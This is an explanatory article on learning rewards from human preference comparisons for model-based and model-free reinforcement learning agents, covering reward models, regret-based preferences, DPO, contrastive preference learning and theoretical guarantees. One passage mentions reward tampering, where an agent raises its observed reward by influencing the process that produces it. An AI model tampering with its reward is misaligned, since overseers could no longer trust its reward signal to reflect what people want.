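# Aligning Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Human Preferences

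## Preference learning and the two kinds of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In chess, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who won. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors. Preference learning avoids the need to write the reward by hand. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the agent trains on the fitted reward.

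Model-based agents learn to predict the effects of their actions, while model-free agents do not. Most research on preference learning has used model-free agents.

### A robot in a maze

A small robot in a maze of square cells with one exit can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the cell the robot is in. Its *actions* are steps north, south, east or west. The *transition* is the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state, and it is usually probabilistic. Because the robot's wheels slip, a step north might succeed nine times in ten and leave the robot where it was the tenth time. The *reward* is a number for each state and action, say 1 for the step through the exit and 0 for every other step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each cell.

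Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process and add one more number to it, the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The *value function* of a policy π is then the total discounted reward to expect from a state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, the wheels never slip, and the policy takes the robot out in three steps. The value of the starting cell is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The value is 0.9 one cell nearer the exit and 1 in the last cell. A robot with these values could find the exit by moving to cells with higher values, but only if it knew which action leads to which cell.

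### Learning without a model

In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy or a value function from the rewards it experiences, without learning to predict what the environment will do.

In value learning, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step, the standard algorithm, Q-learning, moves the old estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. In the maze, the estimate for the step through the exit rises first. The next time the robot enters the cell before the exit, part of that value passes back to the step that brought it there, and so on back towards the start. Eventually the robot picks the action with the highest Q in each cell. It stores how much reward to expect after each action, but not where the action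 leads.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The robot runs the maze many times, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that brought less. In practice, a second network usually learns a value function to estimate the expected reward. This design is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic.

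### Three uses of a world model

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses a model that predicts the effects of actions, which it either learns or gets from its designers. It uses the model to plan or to train a policy. A learned model is called a world model or dynamics model. For the maze robot, it would amount to a map that also shows where the wheels slip.

The most direct use of a map is to consult it before each step. In model predictive control (MPC) a planner, meaning a procedure that searches over action sequences, looks several steps ahead for the sequence with the best predicted score. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, often a single action, and the planner starts again from wherever the robot has ended up. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, write the score of a plan of H actions as

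$$\hat{Q} = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{u} R(\hat{z}_{t+u}, a_{t+u}) + \gamma^{H} V(\hat{z}_{t+H})$$

Here z is a latent state, the list of numbers into which a network compresses an observation, and the hat marks states that the world model predicted. R is a learned reward, and V is a learned value function that estimates the total reward beyond the planning horizon. A common search method is the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those.

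The reference point for this approach is TD-MPC2, which Hansen and colleagues published in 2024. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it handled 104 simulated control tasks with one fixed configuration and outperformed both SAC, a standard model-free algorithm, and DreamerV3, a model-based agent that plans in a different way. It also requires a lot of computation, predicting about 9,200 latent states for every action according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026). Progress since then has largely been in learning from less experience. Evers and colleagues built on BMPC, a strong recent method in the same family, and report that their version reaches BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps. To their knowledge, it is the most sample-efficient method on two standard sets of simulated-robot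 tasks.

DreamerV3 belongs to a line of agents that use a world model to generate practice for the policy. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts what follows, a learned reward scores it, and the policy chooses again, producing an imagined trajectory. The agent improves its policy on thousands of these trajectories and afterwards acts without using the model, so the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies the method as "background planning". In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, each imagined trajectory runs for 15 steps, and a value function estimates the rewards after that. The policy is trained with an ordinary actor-critic update. The two kinds of learning therefore differ in where the experience comes from, and a model-based agent can contain a complete model-free algorithm.

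The latest agent in the line is Dreamer 4. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it interact with the game during training. The goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes, each an hour long, but it was the first agent to do so from recordings alone. The benefit of imagined practice is clearer for the iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a large pretrained vision-language model and learned to copy the human players.

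By 2026 the same idea had spread to robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers methods that improve an instruction-following policy inside a learned simulator, because physical practice is expensive. These methods are vulnerable to simulator errors, which compound with each simulated step, and the policy's actions determine which situations the simulator must predict accurately. World-VLA-Loop, one of the systems in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), therefore adds the behaviour of each updated policy to the simulator's training data.

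A world model can also support tree search, the technique behind the strongest game-playing programs. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which turns the current observation into a hidden state and grows a tree of possible futures from it. Each simulation follows promising actions to the edge of the tree, uses the world model to add one more state, estimates that state's value, and passes the estimate back up to every state on the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, the agent picks its action according to how often the search tried each one.

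MuZero's model is unusual in that it learns to predict only the reward, the value and the policy. Its hidden state need not resemble the board or the screen. In a MuZero robot, that state could leave out the colour of the maze walls, and even the layout, as long as the predicted rewards and values were correct.

MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. On 57 Atari games it reached a median of 2,041% of a human tester's score, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time. To see what the model contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, the altered agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. More search during play helped far less in Atari than in Go. By the end of training, the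 Atari policy played well with a single simulation, apparently because it had learned what the search had found.

Some later research tries to make the search more efficient. *TransZero* (2025), for example, uses a transformer network to expand the tree in parallel. Researchers have also applied MuZero's training objective to robot control. Evers and colleagues classify the whole TD-MPC family as MuZero-style because its reward and value networks learn from states predicted by the world model.

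### From human choices to a reward

All of these agents take the reward as given. The procedure of Christiano and colleagues produces one from human judgements, as follows.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts the record into trajectory segments, each one to two seconds of observations and actions.
2. A person watches two segments as short film clips and prefers one, calls them equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare. The program discards pairs of the last sort.
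3. A reward model, which is a neural network, scores every step of both segments. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two totals into a predicted probability that the person prefers the one or the other.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the choices people made.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as possible.

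These steps run side by side, so the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

Write $\hat{r}$ for the reward model and σ¹ and σ² for the segments. The predicted probability that the person prefers σ¹ is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where o is an observation and a an action. This is a logistic function of the difference between the two totals. The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons,

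$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

in which μ records the answer: all its weight goes on the preferred segment, or half on each after a tie.

In the maze example, suppose one clip shows the robot heading for the exit and another shows it turning in circles. The reward model gives the three steps of the first clip 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.5, and the three steps of the second 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training makes a larger correction when the answer is less expected. It moves the two totals apart with a strength of 0.27 if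 the person prefers the first clip, and closer together with a strength of 0.73 if the person prefers the second.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every step in both clips leaves it at 0.73, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards before training the policy. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71. This assumption matters most for confident predictions. It limits the loss from any one answer to about 3, whereas a single mistaken answer on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would otherwise produce a loss of about 10. They trained several reward models at once, averaged their outputs, and used the disagreement between them to decide which pairs to show people.

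With 700 human comparisons, the agent performed almost as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but never passed the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This task had no true reward to use as a baseline.

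When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. The policy had moved to situations that no rater had judged. Developers of language models have met the same constraint. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Raters of language model outputs often answer on a scale of five or eight points, which developers then reduce to a choice between two texts. The loss is often the one given above, although direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the choices without a separate reward model.

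### What the pipeline assumes about the agent

For the fifth step, Christiano and colleagues used two model-free policy-gradient algorithms. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update, for the simulated robots. They wrote that any reinforcement-learning algorithm suited to the domain would work, but they preferred policy-gradient methods because these cope well with a reward that keeps changing.

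A year later, a group with several of the same members made this freedom a principle. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divided the problem of getting agents to do what users intend into a "What?", which the reward model learns, and a "How?", which the agent learns. Their agenda explicitly assumes that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Both assumptions concern people and the reward model. The agenda requires very little of the agent, which could use Q-learning or policy gradients, and the group considered it an advantage that developers could plug in a more capable agent as soon as one existed.

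Leike and colleagues listed model-based reinforcement learning as one of ten approaches that might help with the open problems in their agenda. They expected that an agent with a world model could discover unacceptable outcomes while planning and so avoid them, could ask people about outcomes that had not happened yet, and would adapt faster when the reward model changed. They also hoped for a principled answer to reward tampering, in which an agent raises its observed reward by influencing the process that produces it. They noted that all of this requires the reward model to be accurate for actions the agent never takes, and elsewhere in the paper they admit that they know of no principled way to ensure that.

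Preference learning also works with model-based reinforcement learning. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) kept the Bradley-Terry loss but replaced A2C and TRPO with a learned world model and an MPC planner. They also took the clips for comparison from the planner's simulated trajectories. They say earlier work had mostly been model-free or had assumed that the dynamics were known.

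The preference loss is defined over segments, choices and scores. It does not include the transition rule, so it is the same for model-based and model-free agents. The agents differ in where they use the learned reward scores. A2C needs rewards only for states that the agent has actually reached. A planner like TD-MPC2's evaluates about 9,200 predicted states before each action, most of which the agent will never visit and no person has ever judged. The open question is whether it matters that the agent learns the environment's dynamics.

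## What the preferences are fitted to, and what a planner can use

Minimising the preference loss produces per-step scores that explain people's choices, but these scores may be either rewards or advantages. An advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Some methods skip the scores and fit a policy directly. All three approaches can lead to the same behaviour in the environment that produced the data. Their behaviour differs when the environment changes, which is when a world model should be most useful.

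To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent starts in state S. Going left leads to room L, where a door leads to a goal worth 10. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 6. No other step earns a reward, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so the best policy is to go left and then through the door.

### Two models of how people choose

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the rewards collected within each clip, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) calls the partial-return model. Suppose a person watches two one-step clips from S, one going left and collecting 0, the other going right and collecting 6. The model predicts that the person prefers "right" with a probability above 99%, but anyone who knows about the goal behind the door would probably choose left. *Contrastive Preference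 Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar problem with tasks that reward only reaching a goal. Two clips that stop short of the goal have the same partial return, even if one moves towards it and the other moves away.

The alternative is the regret model, which Knox and several co-authors proposed in 2022. It assumes that people judge how far each action falls short of the best decision. If V\* and Q\* are the values of states and actions for an agent that acts optimally from then on, the optimal advantage is their difference:

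$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The regret model puts advantages where the partial-return model has rewards:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma^1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma^2} A^*\right)$$

In the example, V\*(S) is 10. Going left still allows a return of 10, while going right gives 6. The advantages are therefore 0 for left, −4 for right, and 0 for going through the door. For the same two clips, the regret model predicts that the person prefers "left" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

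The two models agree if both clips run to the end of the episode. The totals are then 10 and 6, and the difference is 4 under either model. According to Knox and colleagues, the models agree whenever the clips start in the same state, end in terminal states and contain no random transitions. Clips of one or two seconds rarely meet these conditions.

Knox and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the regret model assigned a higher likelihood to a recorded set of human preferences and needed fewer labels, but they do not claim that it describes everyone. For planning, the main difference is that V\* depends on the transition rule. A person who prefers "left" in the one-step comparison expects the door to open, so the data reflect that belief about the dynamics as well as the person's goals.

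### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The same program can fit either preference model, because both compare sums over steps. The network it trains, which developers call a reward model, learns approximate rewards if people choose by partial return, but advantages if they choose by regret. In the second case, the reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the sum of the advantages as though they were rewards.

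Knox and colleagues found that this mistake does surprisingly little damage as long as the environment stays the same. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all other actions have negative advantages, so the highest possible total reward from any state is 0. An agent gets that total by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

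The mistake can even speed up learning, because an advantage already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. In 100 small environments, Q-learning needed less experience when it used learned advantages as the reward than when it used the true reward. An agent with accurate advantages doesn't need Q-learning at all, because it can take the action with the highest advantage.

Errors in the learned advantages cause more trouble. As with rewards, the preference data cannot determine a constant added to every step's score, and this constant can change which behaviour is optimal if episodes vary in length. If walking in a circle earns a positive total, an agent that maximises the sum of these scores will never finish the task, and if every circle loses points, it will try to end the episode even where it should continue.

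Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the highest total advantage around any loop correctly predicted which agent did better. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the bias. A planner that compares plans of different lengths would have the same bias.

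Knox and colleagues also use this result to explain why preference training works for chatbots. Developers often treat each reply as a single decision, which amounts to setting γ to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. That is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the highest-scoring reply is also the best one for the whole conversation.

### Shutting the door

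Suppose the door is now permanently shut, so an agent that goes left stays in L and collects nothing. Even if the agent's world model has learned to predict this perfectly, the planner's next action still depends on which quantity it sums.

| What the planner adds up | Total for left | Total for right | Choice | Reward received |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| True rewards | 0 | 6 | Right | 6 |
| Old advantages | 0 | −4 | Left | 0 |

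Without randomness or discounting, an advantage equals r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), where s′ is the next state. For the step to the left, that is 0 + 10 − 10. The first 10 is the value of room L when the door still opened. Over a plan of H steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V^*(s_H) - V^*(s_0)$$

In the original environment, a planner using this score could look one step ahead and act optimally. The score has the same form as the one TD-MPC2 uses, with the rewards along the plan plus a value for the final state, minus a constant that is the same for every plan. After the door shuts, both values are out of date. A better world model does not help, because the planner already predicts correctly that the agent will be stuck in L but overestimates the value of being there.

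Model-free agents have the same problem. Q-learning with the old advantages as its reward would keep going left, no matter how often it found the door shut. With the true reward, it would still go left at first, then lower its estimate of the value of "left" and eventually switch to "right". Whether the agent can adapt depends on what the preferences are fitted to, and a world model mainly makes the adaptation faster.

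Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation under changed dynamics as a reason to learn a reward. The example shows that this requires the reward to depend on the outcome. Knox and colleagues define the reward on the state, the action and the next state, but Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores only an observation and an action. If such a model has learned to give 10 points for pushing the door in L, it will still give 10 points when the door is shut, and the planner will go left again.

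A program can learn a reward from people who choose by regret. It has to find a reward whose optimal advantages explain their choices, so it needs those advantages for each candidate reward it tries. Knox and colleagues consider this a research challenge for complex tasks, and Hejna and colleagues write that existing algorithms appear unsuitable for anything beyond simple grid worlds. A world model could in principle help, since planning under a candidate reward is one way to compute its advantages.

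### A model-free agent with dynamics in its reward

A reward model can learn about outcomes even when the agent does not plan. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, suspected that people judge an action by its consequences, which a network can hardly learn from a few hundred comparisons. They therefore gave the reward model a second task, predicting the next state. One part of the network compresses the current state and action into features. A simple layer predicts a compressed version of the next state from these features, and another predicts the reward.

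The prediction task needs no human labels, so the features can be trained on everything the agent has experienced. The agent remains model-free. Metcalf and colleagues added their method, REED, mainly to PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from preferences, and tried two prediction losses. The distillation loss trains the network to predict a next state that resembles the real one. The contrastive loss trains it to pick out the real next state from several candidates.

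The table gives the average return over training, as a fraction of what an agent with the true reward achieved. All labels came from simulated teachers.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
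| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With 50 labels, the better version of REED came fairly close to PEBBLE's performance with 500 labels on the walker and the cheetah, and exceeded it on the quadruped. The paper's abstract gives REED's score on the quadruped with 50 labels as 83%, but the detailed results list that figure under a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net, and list REED at 65% or 31%, depending on the version.

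The gains were smaller on tasks where a robot arm manipulated objects. With 2,500 labels for pressing a button, the contrastive version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49. The distillation version failed altogether on these tasks, because successive observations were so similar that the network learned to give them the same features. Metcalf and colleagues also tried an extra task that used altered images and did not involve learning dynamics. It made almost no difference with 50 labels on the walker, so the benefit seems to come from learning the dynamics.

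REED makes better use of human labels, but it does not make the reward independent of the dynamics. It computes its features from the state and action alone. In the example, the features for pushing the door in L would predict reaching the goal until the network had seen enough failed attempts. Unlike an ordinary reward model, REED could learn from these attempts without new labels.

### Fitting the policy directly

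Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL) skips both the reward and the reinforcement learning. It relies on a result about agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. If α is the weight of the bonus, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage of such an agent determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The regret model needs only advantages, so α log π can take their place. The loss for a preferred clip σ⁺ and a rejected clip σ⁻ becomes

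$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips. Because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, the arbitrary constant disappears too. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and there are unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has tried, so in practice the researchers add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

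With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six simulated robot-arm tasks tested when the policy received the state directly. With camera images, it performed about as well as P-IQL, which learns a reward and then applies offline reinforcement learning. CPL trained about 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL and had 2.1 million parameters to P-IQL's 9.6 million. However, the labels in these tests came from a simulated teacher that followed the regret model.

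The results with real human choices were mixed. CPL outscored P-IQL by 109 to 89 on one set of recordings of a hopping robot, but trailed it by 48 to 72 on one set for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels don't fit the regret model because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it would mean that the right method depends on how the raters chose their labels.

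Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does something similar for language models. It compares the model π with a reference model, π_ref, usually a copy from before preference training. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{logistic}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

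where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which every clip consists of one action and both clips start from the same state.

As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DPO originally rewarded a response as a whole. Later work divides the response into tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The state is then the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. In this setting, *2D-DPO* (2024) gives the total reward of a response as

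$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

V\* now includes the penalty for departing from the reference model. Two responses to the same prompt share V\*(s₀), so it cancels in a comparison. Rearranging the definitions for a single token gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

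which is the same expression as for the advantage in the shut-door example. DPO's implicit reward for a token therefore includes the value of the continuations that the token makes possible. *From r to Q* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that a language model's raw output scores are always the optimal Q-values for some reward. How well DPO's token scores reflect each token's real contribution depends on the training data, according to *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which assumes that the reward of a response is a weighted sum over its tokens.

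A planner can use a fitted policy in two ways. It can use the policy to pick candidate actions and score their predicted outcomes with a separate reward, much as MuZero's search does. This works with any policy, though a poor one wastes much of the search. It can also use the policy's log-probabilities as the score, but those are advantages and go out of date in the same way. With α = 1, the optimal policy in S goes left with 98% probability, and the log-probabilities of left and right still differ by 4 after the door shuts.

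This weakness hardly matters within a single language model response, because appending a token to a given text always produces the same new text. A search could use the sum of DPO's implicit rewards to rank unfinished responses, since the sum includes the value of the text so far. The dynamics become uncertain once the response reaches a user, because the model does not control the user's next message.

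A fitted policy can also be easier to reuse than a fitted reward when the task changes but the dynamics do not. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied preferences from people who had different goals but all wanted the agent to avoid the same hazards. A reward model learned to prefer safe behaviour, but it also learned the goal of the group that supplied the most data. Adding its score to the reward for a new task pulled the agent towards that group's goal.

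Lin and Brown instead fitted a set of policies to the preferences and trained a higher-level policy to combine those policies for the new task. This greatly reduced safety violations, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as agents trained with the true safety signal. The regret model is still used in this area. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL for the reasons Hejna and colleagues gave.

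### What theory guarantees for each kind of agent

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that if people choose by reward, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from their choices with little or no more experience than it would need to learn from the reward itself. Their method places an interface between the algorithm and the person.

1. The agent acts at random once, and the interface keeps the trajectory as a reference.
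2. The interface maintains a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, the interface has people compare the two trajectories many times. It converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the functions that do not fit.

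The algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward, and Wang and colleagues show how to make any standard algorithm somewhat tolerant. The algorithm then needs as many episodes as it would with the true reward. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward is and how much error the algorithm tolerates. The interface can also work with single steps instead of whole trajectories.

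Wang and colleagues apply the result to both kinds of agent. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their upper bounds for getting within ε of the best policy are:

| Algorithm | What it learns | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | A model of a small environment | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ |
| GOLF | A Q-function, without a model | $d_Q H^4 \ln N_Q/\epsilon^2$ | $d_Q d_r^2 H^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ |
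| OMLE | A model from a general class | $H^2 d_P K^2 \ln N_P/\epsilon^2 + H d_r K/\epsilon$ | $d_r^3/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ |

H is the length of an episode, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The d terms measure how hard it is to learn the reward (d_r), the Q-function (d_Q) and the transitions (d_P). N_Q and N_P are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and models, and K is the number of policies that OMLE uses to explore in each round. α is the smallest slope of the curve that maps a difference in reward to a preference probability.

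These upper bounds apply to different classes of problem, so they do not show which kind of agent is better, only that both can learn from preferences. The number of comparisons OMLE needs does not depend on how complicated the dynamics are. Wang and colleagues also built a version of OMLE that uses the preferences directly. This version reduces the cubic dependence on d_r to a linear one, but its bound on the number of comparisons includes the difficulty of learning the transitions.

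The guarantees need strong assumptions. The true reward must be among the candidates, and the interface must be given the exact curve. The curve must also have some slope everywhere, so people must sometimes choose the worse trajectory. If someone always picks the better one, their choices reveal only a ranking. Knowing that 10 beats 6 and 6 beats 0 is not enough to decide between a certain 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope α can shrink exponentially with the length of the episode, and because the bounds contain 1/α², the number of comparisons can become very large.

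Human preferences may also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward can represent such preferences, so a planner has no rewards to add up. In this case, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy by having two copies of the agent compete. If people judge only the final state, each copy can run an existing algorithm for rewards that change. If they judge whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues use an adapted version of OMLE, which learns a model.

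Many projects have only a fixed set of recordings and human choices. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this offline case with unknown transitions. Their algorithm collects all the reward functions that explain the choices well and all the transition models that explain the recordings well. It then picks the policy with the best result under the least favourable combination, measured relative to a reference set of trajectories. With N pairs of trajectories, the policy falls short of a target policy by at most

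$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}_r/\delta)}{N}} + H r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_P^2 \log(H\mathcal{N}_P/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. The first term covers errors in the reward, and the second covers errors in the world model and vanishes if the transitions are known. C_r and C_P measure how poorly the data cover the target policy's behaviour, κ is the inverse of the smallest slope, r_max is the largest possible reward for a trajectory, c is a constant, and the 𝒩 terms measure the size of the two sets of candidates. Both terms shrink as the data grow, so a model-based agent can learn the reward and the dynamics from the same recordings.

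The data must cover the target policy well, which is harder to achieve when learning from preferences. In ordinary offline learning, it is enough for the data to include each of the target policy's steps sufficiently often. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when people judge whole trajectories. In the worst case, a shortfall by a factor of 2 at each step grows to a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, over ten steps.

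Comparing single actions avoids this problem. Zhan and colleagues assume that people choose between two actions in the same state according to Q\*. They fit the advantages to these choices and take the best action in each state, which requires no transition model. The data must cover the states that the optimal policy visits, and the best action must usually be clearly better than the others. The method also relies on people to foresee the long-term consequences of an action, and if the dynamics change, the learned advantages still reflect the old ones.

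Planning against the least favourable combination is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest a simpler approximation for practical use. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the sets of candidates with a two-player game and gives an efficient algorithm with a proven guarantee.

All these guarantees apply to the environment that produced the data. Wang and colleagues also require that people compare only trajectories the agent has carried out, because artificial ones, such as images of random pixels, may be hard to judge. Their theorems therefore do not cover comparisons between trajectories generated by a world model.

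## Asking people about imagined behaviour

Wang and colleagues excluded artificial trajectories because people might find them hard to judge. Other researchers show people such trajectories, mainly for safety. Suppose the robot's maze contains an open stairwell. A robot that learns by trial and error has to fall down the stairs before anyone can mark the fall as bad. With a world model, the program can generate a clip of the fall for a person to judge without moving the robot.

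*Safe exploration* is the problem of learning about dangers without causing accidents. A world model makes this easier, but it can only generate a convincing fall if its training data contain falls or something close to them. Collecting those data takes time and may itself be dangerous. Comparisons with model-free agents can favour either approach, depending on whether they account for this time and danger.

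### Composing questions from scratch

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a system called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). It assumes that the user can recognise good and unsafe states but that each answer takes a lot of effort to obtain. It works in three stages.

1. The agent explores with random actions and without human feedback. The program uses the record to train a world model and a model of the situations in which episodes start.
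2. The program composes imagined trajectories, and the user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the program uses it to compose the next trajectories. This continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
3. An MPC planner acts in the environment, using the world model and the finished reward model.

The reward model consists of several neural networks, four in the experiments, each of which estimates the probability of each label. The program averages their estimates into $\bar p$ and gives each label c a fixed reward R_c:

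$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar{p}(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

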